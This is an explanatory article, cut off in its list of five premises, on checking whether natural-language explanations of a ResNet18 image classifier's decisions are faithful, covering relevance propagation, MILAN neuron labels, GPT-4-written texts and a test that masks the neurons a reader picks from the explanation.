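# Masking the neurons an explanation names, as a test of whether the explanation is faithful

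## Faithful and plausible explanations of an image classifier's decision

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "lakeside" or "wall clock". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. There are millions of these weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why a network chose "lakeside" for a particular photograph. Explanation methods try to give the reason in a form people can use, and researchers then need a way to check that it is the right reason. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes one such check. A person reads an explanation and picks the parts of the network that seem to have mattered, and the researchers switch those parts off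 to see whether the prediction changes.

### From pixels to a class

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network processes the grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three positions high and three wide. At each place in the picture the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function (commonly one that turns negative totals into zero). In symbols, the result is

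$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

where the $a_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_{ij}$ the weights, $b_j$ the constant and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. The filter then moves along and repeats the sum with the same weights. Its results form an activation map, a coarse picture with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in later layers work on the maps of earlier layers, so they can respond to more complicated patterns than an edge or a patch of colour.

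Wojciechowski and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a whole filter together with its activation map, which is the sense that matters for their test. Such a neuron detects one kind of pattern across the entire image. Some writers instead use the word for the sum at a single position.

The classifier in their experiment was ResNet18, the smallest of a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its first layer has 64 filters and turns a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 64 maps of 112 × 112. Four groups of layers follow, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters per layer, while the maps shrink from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7. Counting each filter as one neuron, the network has 3,904 neurons in 17 convolutional layers. One last layer of a different type makes up the 18 in its name. Shortcut connections add the input of each small block of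 layers to the block's output, so some information bypasses the filters in between.

After the last convolution the network averages each of the 512 maps into a single number, $\bar a_k$. This step discards the position of the pattern and keeps only how strongly it was present overall. The final layer computes a raw score, the logit, for each class $c$ as a weighted sum of those averages, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

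$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{512} w_{ck}\,\bar a_k, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If there were only three classes, with logits of 5, 4 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. ResNet18 calculates probabilities for 1,000 classes in the same way and predicts the class with the highest probability.

### What an explanation can look like

The most common kind of explanation is a heat map, which colours each pixel or region by its importance to the prediction. One method, occlusion, covers a patch of the picture, runs the classifier again and records how far the score of the class fell. Other methods work backwards from the prediction and divide the score among the pixels. An explanation can also be a list of concepts, such as colours, materials or parts of objects, which correspond to patterns in the network's internal activations.

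A natural-language explanation gives the reason for a classifier's decision in sentences. For a photograph the classifier labelled "lakeside", the method of Wojciechowski and colleagues produced a text about water in the lower half, mountains in the upper half and walkways near the bottom. A heat map could also have marked the lower half, but the viewer would have had to guess whether the water mattered or only its colour.

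These explanations concern a single decision rather than what usually distinguishes a class. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of bicycles. Wheels and handlebars may usually distinguish bicycles, but a classifier that recognizes a bicycle in a photograph where both are hidden must have used other evidence, perhaps the cyclist.

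### Convincing the reader and reporting the decision

Two classifiers might both label a photograph of a lake under a wide sky "lakeside", possibly with the same probability. The first relies on neurons that respond to water. The second relies mostly on neurons that respond to sky, because lakes in its training pictures nearly always appeared with a lot of open sky. The explanation "lakeside, because there is water" is equally convincing for both classifiers, since a reader can see the water in the photograph, but it is wrong about the second.

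Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. In their example, a judge receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a third quality, utility, meaning whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do.

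Faithfulness in this sense is a matter of degree. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out and will differ from what the model did on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to nearly any explanation method. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. For example, the lake classifier might well use water, sky and shoreline together. An explanation that mentions only the water would then be partly faithful, but less faithful than one that mentions all three.

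Explanations written as sentences are especially likely to be plausible without being faithful. An image-captioning program works from the photograph and has no access to the classifier's computation, so it could write the same sentence about water for both lake classifiers. Giving the program the predicted class helps somewhat, but as Wojciechowski and colleagues point out, it still has no information about how the classifier reached that prediction. Training a text generator on human-written explanations does not solve this either, because it teaches the generator what sounds like a good reason to people.

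The classifier that depends on the sky is invented, but real classifiers have relied on similar shortcuts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that was very accurate on pictures of horses but relied mainly on a source tag in the corner, present in about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset. A neural network trained on the same data did not depend on the tag, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the picture, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a classifier whose "daisy" class depended more on the vegetation in the background than on the form of the flower. Accuracy on test pictures does not reveal such shortcuts, because they work there too. Almost anyone would have accepted the explanation "horse, because there is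 a horse and rider", even though the horse classifier relied mainly on the tag.

### Why the text alone cannot settle it

The sentence about water is identical for the two lake classifiers, so reading it cannot show which of them it fits. Inspecting the network without changing it is not enough either. A neuron that responds to water will be active in both classifiers because the picture contains water, but the later layers of the second classifier may give that activity almost no weight when they compute the score for "lakeside".

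We can distinguish the two cases with an intervention, which means changing only one thing in the image and running the classifier again. If someone paints over the water, the probability of "lakeside" should fall much more for the first classifier than for the second. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the source tag this way. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, while the neural network's score hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

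The same approach can test a written explanation. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests eight models that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. The researchers used an image editor to remove a single object, measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed, and checked whether the explanation had mentioned that object. Explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal changed the probabilities a lot, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal made little difference. Because editing can leave traces in a picture, the researchers also ran pictures through the editor without removing anything. Removing an object changed the probabilities more, so editing traces alone do not explain the result.

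Researchers can also change the network instead of the picture. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) forced chosen neurons of a scene classifier to output zero, without retraining it. The four neurons that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Turning off those four, out of 512 in the layer, reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Turning off the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%, but accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. These figures are averages over many pictures, so they do not explain any single decision. But they show that switching off a few neurons can damage one class and leave the rest of the classifier mostly intact, which must be possible for a test based on masking to work.

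### Pixel-flipping

Masking things in order of importance is modelled on an older test of heat maps called pixel-flipping. According to *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), the test began with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels can be treated as black or white, so a researcher could remove one by flipping it. Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs in 2015. They ranked the regions of a picture by their importance in the heat map, replaced the top region with random values, recorded the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted, and went on to the next region. If the heat map correctly identifies the regions that mattered, the score should fall quickly.

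They summarised each curve as the average fall over all the steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ replacements, $f$ is the score of the class, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets mean an average over pictures. The measure depends on the order of removal as well as on how far the score finally falls. Suppose a score starts at 0.9 and three replacements take it to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average fall is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7)/4, or about 0.43. If the same three regions are replaced in the opposite order and the score goes to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the average fall is 0.25.

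A falling curve means little by itself, since enough damage to a picture will lower almost any score. Samek and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of heat map with a random order, on 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets. The best method was well ahead of random on all three datasets. Another, based on how sensitive the score was to tiny changes in each pixel, did worse than random on one. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), the widely used Grad-CAM heat maps did only slightly better than a random order on one convolutional network, with an area under the score curve of 0.486 against 0.498, where lower is better. On a second network they did slightly worse than random, at 0.544 against 0.508.

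Even a steep fall in the score can be misleading. In a later review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) found that removing the pixels picked out by Integrated Gradients made the score collapse at first and then level off. With 10% of its pixels removed, a picture of a dog had lost most of its score but still looked almost untouched. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern that made it a picture of a dog.

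The neuron-masking test keeps the ordered removal and the comparison with a rival, but it removes neurons instead of pixels, and a person who has read the explanation decides the order.

### Proxies that can disagree

None of these tests can be checked against a known correct explanation. Samek and colleagues note in the review that an expert could write one down only if they already understood how the network decides. The tests substitute for that missing explanation and remain in general use. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) describe curves of this type as a common way to assess faithfulness, but still call the verification of heat maps an open research question.

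Masking a pixel means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 heat-map methods on one network and found that their ranking depended heavily on the replacement value. They also proved that this problem arises even when the model is a weighted sum of pixels. For example, if two pixels have values 10 and 1 and weights 1 and 3, setting each to zero changes the score by 10 and 3 respectively, so the first pixel matters more. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score three times as much through the second pixel, so the second matters more. Both answers are valid because the two tests measure different things.

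Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found this problem with a classifier of breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. When they blacked out parts of the scan, the heat-map methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random order scored 0.355 (lower is better again), so the test barely distinguished the methods from random. When they instead blocked the same parts from the network's internal computation, the two best methods scored 0.336 and random scored 0.512. Some researchers now repeat the test with a second replacement as a precaution. *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses an average colour in the main test and a blurred copy of the picture in the repeat.

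Scores on different tests of written reasoning do not always improve together either. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained language models to score better on one faithfulness test and then measured their scores on the others. Among four tests that tamper with the model's written reasoning, training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and in 51 of 72 on a second.

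## How an explanation comes to name neurons, and whether the names are right

Wojciechowski and colleagues tested explanations produced in four steps. A scoring method rates the classifier's neurons by their contribution to the prediction and keeps the ten highest. A labelling program gives each of the ten a short description. A simple rule then records where in the photograph each neuron was active, and a language model turns this record into a few sentences. A mistake at any step ends up in the same fluent text, where a reader cannot spot it.

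### Scoring the neurons

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the score of the predicted class and divides it among the neurons of the layer before. It then divides each of those shares among the neurons one layer further back, and so on towards the picture. The rule for each step is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the later layer and $z_{ij}$ is what the earlier neuron $i$ contributed to it, namely the activation of $i$ times the weight that connects the two. Suppose a later neuron has a relevance of 0.8, and two earlier neurons contributed 3 and 1 to it. The first gets three quarters of the relevance, or 0.6, and the second gets 0.2. A neuron that feeds several later neurons collects a share from each.

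The shares always add up to the amount divided, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. The method is attractive because each score is a portion of the prediction. Wojciechowski and colleagues chose it mainly because it scores neurons, whereas methods such as Grad-CAM score pixels or regions of the picture. The rule gives a relevance to every position in a filter's activation map, and their sum is the filter's score.

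The calculation is easiest to follow at the end of the network, where the logit is a weighted sum of 512 averaged maps. Suppose the map of a neuron that responds to water averages 2.0 and has a weight of 0.5 for "lakeside", so it adds 1.0 to the logit. If the map of a neuron that responds to sky averages 3.0 but has a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.3. The water neuron therefore gets the higher relevance score, even though the sky neuron is more active.

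### From fifteen pictures to a label

A relevance score indicates that a neuron mattered, but not what the neuron responds to. To describe that, the pipeline uses MILAN, a program from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022). MILAN runs a large collection of pictures through the classifier, keeps the 15 that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where it was active. A captioning model then searches for a phrase describing what those regions have in common. To train this model, the researchers collected about 60,000 descriptions of some 20,000 neurons in seven networks, with three people describing each neuron.

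People's descriptions are often accurate but too general. For one neuron that responded specifically to text on screens, they wrote simply "text". MILAN corrects for this by choosing the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $E$ is the set of 15 marked pictures, $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe this set as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron. The criterion is a weighted form of pointwise mutual information, and it gives higher scores to phrases that suit these pictures and that people seldom use for others. Suppose "text" has a probability of 0.10 for these pictures and 0.05 in general, while "text on screens" has 0.08 and 0.001. "Text" would score higher on fit alone, but with $\lambda$ at 0.2, the value MILAN uses, the scores are −1.70 for "text" and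 −1.14 for "text on screens", so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase. A $\lambda$ of 1 would give ordinary pointwise mutual information, but it penalises common words such as "the" so heavily that the descriptions become clumsy.

MILAN uses a modified version of Show, Attend and Tell, a captioning model that is also one of the rival explanation methods in the 2024 experiment. The rival method captions the photograph itself, while MILAN captions the images that most strongly activate a particular neuron. Wojciechowski and colleagues argue that captioning therefore doesn't make their explanations less faithful, as long as the labels are good enough.

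### The "lakeside" explanation

The next step divides each neuron's activation map into a three-by-three grid of named cells, such as "top-left corner" and "center". A cell counts as active if its activation exceeds half of the neuron's maximum for that picture. Substitution rules then shorten the list of active cells. Six active cells in the bottom two rows become "lower half" and six in the top two rows become "upper half", so the middle row belongs to both. If more than six cells are active, the recorded location is "entire image".

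For the photograph of a lake mentioned earlier, relevance propagation found neurons that had raised the score of "lakeside". MILAN had labelled at least one of them with a phrase about water, because the 15 pictures that activated it most had water in common. On the grid, its activity fell in the lower half. GPT-4 received the class name and the ten labels with their positions, and turned them into the text about water, mountains and walkways. That text also mentions "items with straight features" at the left and along the bottom, and places the water in both the lower half and the bottom-right corner. The corner is already part of the lower half, so GPT-4 probably merged two neurons with similar labels there.

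The record contains no relevance scores, so GPT-4 cannot tell, except perhaps from the order of the list, whether the water neuron mattered slightly more than the walkway neuron or ten times as much. A reader of its text cannot tell either. The positions are also less informative than they look. Each neuron's threshold is half its own maximum, so even a neuron that barely responded gets a location.

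### When relevance scores mislead

The rule for dividing relevance can assign very large values when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose the later neuron, with a relevance of 0.8, receives 3 from one neuron and −2.9 from another. The sum is only 0.1, so the first gets a relevance of 24 and the second gets −23.2. The total is still 0.8, but the first neuron looks very important even though the second almost cancelled its effect. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, show how this affects heat maps. On a small digit classifier and on VGG16, a much deeper network, the basic rule picked out pixels that they thought did little to explain the prediction.

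Several variants of the rule avoid the problem, but each has a drawback. One adds a small constant to the sum. With a constant of 0.1, the scores in the example become 12 and −11.6, and half of the total relevance disappears. Another counts only positive contributions and gives the whole 0.8 to the first neuron. Nyiri and Gibaru object that users have to adjust or mix such variants to suit the dataset. They propose dividing by the number of inputs instead of their sum, which preserves the total only up to a factor. The choice of variant can therefore change which neurons make the top ten. The 2024 paper gives the basic rule and reports no comparison with the variants.

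ResNet18's shortcut connections add a further complication, because whoever computes the relevance must choose how to divide it between each shortcut and the block it bypasses. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, consider an even split and a split in proportion to the size of the two outputs. If the shortcut outputs 3 and the block outputs 1, a relevance of 0.8 leaves the block with 0.4 under the even split and 0.2 under the proportional one. The filters inside the block share that amount, so the choice of split can double or halve their scores for the same photograph.

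Otsuki and colleagues adopted the proportional split after finding in preliminary experiments that conventional relevance propagation often gave noisy heat maps for ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18. They say the original rule can handle shortcuts that copy the input unchanged but not those that resize it, and ResNet18 has both. Their evidence concerns heat maps rather than rankings of neurons, though both come from the same relevance scores.

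### What the first checks of MILAN found

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's labels with people's descriptions of neurons in networks it was not trained on. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the picture collection also used in the 2024 experiment, MILAN scored 0.35. Ordinary captioning, which lacks MILAN's correction for general phrases, scored 0.27. Network Dissection, an older method that picks one concept from a fixed list, scored 0.25.

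MILAN was an improvement, though its labels agreed only moderately with people's. It labeled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it gave vague labels such as "similar color patterns" to neurons that responded to something absent from its training data. Sometimes it described the surroundings of a marked region instead of the region itself. Its label for a neuron that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues called the comparison a sanity check, not evidence of reliability, and described the labels as partial and possibly noisy.

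Agreement with people is limited evidence that a label is right, because the people and the program described the same pictures that excited the neuron. If those pictures represent the neuron badly, both can agree on a label that is wrong about its behaviour on other pictures.

*CoSy* (2024) gave each neuron's label to an image generator, showed the resulting pictures to the classifier and measured whether they excited the neuron more than ordinary pictures did. Its main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random generated picture excites the neuron more than a random ordinary one, so a useless label should score about 0.5. On 50 neurons from the end of a ResNet18, MILAN scored 0.61, while two other methods, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, both scored 0.93.

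The researchers first tried the test on output neurons, whose correct labels are the names of the classes. Correct names scored 0.98 on ResNet18 and random names 0.47, so the test distinguishes good labels from bad ones. MILAN's low score may still be partly due to the image generator, since it is hard to draw a picture of "similar patterns" or "nothing", but labels that vague are not much use to a reader either. All the methods did worse on earlier layers than on later ones. This could matter for the pipeline, because the 2024 paper does not restrict its choice of neurons to the last layers, although the sample answer in its prompt mentions "the last layer".

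### A label can fit the pictures and miss the neuron

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, explain that checking a label only against the pictures that excite a neuron most can miss that the label is too broad. In their example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" gets a perfect score because it fits all three pictures that excite the neuron, even though it also fits the three that do not. Testing the neuron on new pictures made from the label can miss that the label is too narrow. Pictures of dogs would all excite this neuron, so the label "dog" would get a perfect score even though it leaves out cats.

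They tested 18 measures by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, among them the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept, but the AUC did not. A high AUC in *CoSy* therefore does not rule out a label that covers only part of what activates the neuron.

A larger evaluation, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept assigned to it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation. An image-and-text model judged which of 50,000 pictures contained each concept. For neurons in the last block of a ResNet50, the average correlation was 0.092 for MILAN's labels,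 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect's, and 0.241 for the best method, Linear Explanations.

The researchers then tested the five best methods, which did not include MILAN, with human raters. They used 100 neurons from each of two networks and 90 pictures for each pair of neuron and label, with two people judging every picture. Raters made mistakes in about 13% of judgements in a pilot, so the researchers corrected for this statistically. They also chose the pictures most likely to be informative instead of sampling at random, which reduced the cost to $720. Based on the human judgements alone, Linear Explanations had an average correlation of 0.178 on ResNet50, and the other four methods had between 0.12 and 0.16. The methods that did well with the automatic judge generally did well with people too, which lends some support to MILAN's low automatic score.

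Even the best of these scores is low, partly because one phrase may not be enough to describe a neuron. One version of Linear Explanations rose from 0.179 to 0.292 in the automatic test when it could combine concepts, using more than four per neuron on average. According to the researchers, scores are also low because most methods use only the pictures that activate a neuron most and ignore its weaker responses. MILAN, for example, uses only the top 15 pictures, but the neuron's activation on an ordinary photograph of a lake may be much weaker.

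### Newer labels

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SIEVE, a method that tests labels before accepting them. It generates pictures from each candidate label and counts how many excite the neuron more than 99% of ordinary pictures do. For one ResNet18 neuron, the pictures that excited it had suggested two labels, one about small round beards and the other about a curly dense coat. A person looking at those pictures could easily have accepted either label, but pictures generated from the first excited the neuron strongly 26% of the time, compared with 98% for the second.

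On ResNet50, the success rate was 46% for MILAN, 45% to 58% for the other existing methods and 86% for SIEVE. SIEVE's rate is partly due to selection, because it is an average over only the labels that remain after two steps. The method skips neurons without a clear preference, then discards candidate labels that score below the average on this same measure. Without the second step, it scored 73%. This selection is a drawback for an explanation pipeline, because the neurons that SIEVE would leave unlabelled might be among the ten that mattered most for a prediction.

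MILAN's 46% is also hard to reconcile with *CoSy*, where its labels for a ResNet50 had an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than chance. If 46% of the generated pictures excited a neuron more than 99% of ordinary pictures did, the AUC would be at least about 0.455, even if the other generated pictures excited it less than every ordinary picture did. The two studies used their own selections of neurons, image generators and versions of MILAN, and these choices evidently matter. The evidence supports ranking MILAN near the bottom better than it supports any particular error rate.

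LINE, from Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to propose a label, tests it on generated pictures and repeats the process, usually for ten rounds. For one neuron, the label from the starting list was "pool table", and the final label was "weightlifting". On 100 neurons of a ResNet18, LINE's labels reached an AUC of 0.97, against 0.90 for CLIP-Dissect. But their average correlation with the neurons' activations over the whole picture collection was only 0.057, against 0.041 for CLIP-Dissect. A label can therefore be nearly perfect for generating pictures that activate a neuron and still be a poor guide to how the neuron responds to ordinary pictures.

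The absolute values here also need some caution, because Zaigrajew and colleagues report a correlation of 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet50, while the 2025 evaluation found 0.190 with a similar procedure. Still, the best method in each study scores well below what one would expect if each neuron stood for one nameable thing.

The choice of pictures can change a label too. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far a label's measured score can be from its true score. For the AUC, with confidence $1-\delta$, the error is at most

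$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and $\rho$ is the fraction that show the concept. With 50,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.01 if half of them show the concept but about 0.19 if only one in a thousand does. Specific labels are the most useful to a reader, and they are also the hardest to check. The paper's guarantee for choosing the best label applies to methods that choose from a finite list, which MILAN does not.

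Yan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an explanation that attributes a chest X-ray classifier's prediction of pneumonia to a neuron labelled "lung opacity", when the neuron actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. A doctor who read that explanation would trust the prediction for the wrong reason. A mislabelled water neuron in the "lakeside" explanation would mislead readers in the same way. Wojciechowski and colleagues did not evaluate their classifier's neuron labels separately, but they acknowledge that MILAN and relevance propagation sometimes give wrong results and that the faithfulness of their explanations depends on both.

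The masking test can still work when a label is wrong, because the explanation uses the same MILAN labels as the list from which the reader picks neurons. If both use "water" for a neuron that responds to sky, the reader can still find it by matching the words.

### Errors in the written text

The last step depends on a language model keeping to the record. To test this, Wojciechowski and colleagues showed non-experts records and texts, without the photographs, and asked them five yes-or-no questions. They tested GPT-4, which wrote the explanations in all their other experiments, and Llama 3 70B, which anyone can download.

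| Judgement | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains information not in the record | 8% | 46% |
| Text omits important information | 44% | 64% |
| Text is linguistically correct | 96% | 86% |
| Positions are combined correctly | 82% | 82% |
| Text is acceptable overall | 58% | 58% |

The choice of language model matters, since Llama 3 added unsupported information almost six times as often as the other model. Yet people found the two models' texts acceptable equally often, so overall approval did not indicate whether a text contained invented information. Wojciechowski and colleagues suspect that some raters penalised omissions too harshly for texts that were meant to be summaries. Both language models are now old, and a current one might well do better on all five questions.

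The published examples also contain additions that are harder to classify. For a picture of a volcano, one neuron had a label about a gusher of water, and GPT-4 wrote that this "could be interpreted as lava". For a coral reef, it wrote that similar colour patterns are common in such places. Both comments come from GPT-4's knowledge of what volcanoes and reefs look like, not from the classifier, and they make the neurons sound like sensible reasons for the prediction.

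### Leaving out labels that do not fit

The prompt asks for some of this. It tells GPT-4 to decide which labels do not fit the predicted class and leave them out. GPT-4 may keep labels with an indirect connection, such as "fountain" for the class "sea", because both involve water, but it should not mention "animal heads" in an explanation of "dentist". The prompt also tells GPT-4 not to discuss the discarded labels and to "Never mention that you chose neuron descriptions".

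The prompt includes a sample record for another picture classified as "lakeside". Its ten labels include "nature", "the ocean", "grass" and "the color green", but also "animal heads", "dogs and guinea pig" and "red and white colored objects". The sample answer, which the paper prints in shortened form, mentions the first four. Someone who read only that answer would think the classifier had recognised a lake by its water and vegetation, and would have no reason to ask why neurons labelled with dogs and guinea pigs were among the ten most relevant.

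The instruction is defensible because MILAN makes many mistakes, and a label that seems absurd for the class may simply be wrong. If MILAN labels a trombone neuron "noodle dishes", leaving that label out improves an explanation of "trombone". But GPT-4 has no information about which labels are accurate and can judge only whether they sound right for the class. It will therefore keep a wrong label that happens to fit and remove a correct one that reveals strange behavior in the classifier.

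Such habits are what people most need an explanation to reveal. If the horse classifier that relied on a source tag had a neuron correctly labelled "text", the prompt would give GPT-4 a reason to drop that label and write about the horse and rider instead. Hernandez and colleagues had shown that MILAN can find this kind of shortcut. They trained a ResNet18 on pictures, half of which had the class name printed in a corner, and MILAN's labels for 300 of the 1,024 neurons they examined mentioned text, words or letters. GPT-4 could leave all of these labels out of an explanation of "truck" and still be following its instructions.

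The paper leaves unclear how often GPT-4 removed a neuron that mattered. The 44% omission rate includes both labels GPT-4 dropped as unsuitable and details it cut to save space, and the paper does not count them separately. A list of the discarded labels under each text would have been easy to add and would have let readers judge. Without one, a reader running the masking test has no reason to pick a neuron the text left out, even if that neuron had the highest relevance score of the ten.

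## The masking test step by step, and the argument behind it

In the masking test, Wojciechowski and colleagues gave readers an explanation of one prediction and a list of neurons with their MILAN labels, and asked them to select up to five neurons that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers then masked those neurons and ran the classifier again on the same photograph. They tested their own explanations and those of two rival methods: the captioning model Show, Attend and Tell, and NLX-GPT, which answers questions about pictures and explains its answers.

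### The procedure

The reader's task is mostly to match words. If the explanation says the classifier detected water and mountains, the reader can look for labels such as "water" and "mountains". A short caption like "a boat on a lake" is harder to use, because the reader has to guess which labelled patterns it implies.

The reader picks the neurons in order of supposed influence. The researchers mask the first one and run the classifier, then mask the first two together, and so on up to five, without retraining the network. Masking replaces a neuron's activation map with a fixed value, usually zero, so the later layers receive no sign of that neuron's pattern anywhere in the picture.

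The effect is easiest to calculate for a neuron in the last convolutional layer. The water neuron in the earlier example had an average activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.5 for "lakeside", so setting it to zero takes 1.0 off that class's logit. If "lakeside" started with a probability of 0.62 and the other logits stayed the same, the new probability would be

$$\frac{0.62\,e^{-1}}{0.62\,e^{-1} + 0.38} \approx 0.38$$

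The other logits would normally change too, because each class has its own weight for the neuron. The map of a neuron in an earlier layer passes through many more filters before it affects any logit, so there is no short formula for the effect of masking it.

### Probability drop, flip rate and masking curve

Let $p_j(x; M)$ be the probability of class $j$ for picture $x$ when the neurons in the set $M$ are masked. Let $c$ be the class the network predicted with nothing masked, and $M_k$ the first $k$ neurons the reader picked. The probability drop after $k$ neurons is

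$$\Delta_k(x) = p_c(x; \varnothing) - p_c(x; M_k)$$

A class flip occurs when some other class now has the highest probability:

$$F_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_j\, p_j(x; M_k) \neq c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Averaging over $N$ pictures gives the mean drop and the flip rate:

$$\bar\Delta_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_k(x_i), \qquad \bar F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_k(x_i)$$

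The masking curve plots either average against $k$. It starts at zero, and it can fall as well as rise, because masking another neuron sometimes restores part of the lost probability.

The class $c$ is whatever the network predicted, right or wrong. This matters because the ResNet18 in the experiment classified only 41.4% of the validation pictures correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that faithfulness tests not use the correct answers. An explanation method should be able to explain mistakes too, and a test that relies on correct answers would favour explanations of what the model ought to have done.

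Readers may pick fewer than five neurons, so whoever draws the curve has to decide how to handle the missing steps. Suppose masking five neurons produces a drop of 0.40 for one picture, while the reader of another picked only two, with a drop of 0.10. Carrying the 0.10 forward gives a mean drop of 0.25 at five neurons, while leaving that picture out gives 0.40.

### An invented example

Suppose the network assigns a photograph to "lakeside" with probability 0.62. Explanation A mentions water, mountains and a shoreline. Explanation B mentions water, boats and people. Each reader picks three neurons, and both start with the one labelled "water".

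| Neurons masked | Probability with A | Drop with A | Probability with B | Drop with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

After masking the third neuron that explanation A names, the probability of "seashore" has reached 0.24 and "lakeside" is down to 0.21, so the predicted class changes to "seashore". With explanation B, the prediction remains "lakeside" throughout.

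By this test, A is therefore more faithful than B. Masking only one neuron would not have separated them, which is a good reason to mask several. B still gets some credit for the water, which fits the view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. But B would have scored almost the same if it had mentioned only water and its reader had stopped there. The drop alone does not show whether an explanation only leaves out real reasons or also adds false ones.

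### Five premises

Getting from these numbers to the conclusion that A reflects the decision better takes five premises:

1. The labels are right. Each neuron on the list responds to the pattern its label names.
2. The reader's choice comes from the explanation, rather than from the photograph, the name of the class or general knowledge about lakes.
3. The baselines had a fair chance. If a rival explanation had described the influential patterns, its reader could have found the matching neurons on the list.
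4. Masking removes the neuron's contribution and does nothing else.
5. A larger effect means the decision relied more on those neurons.

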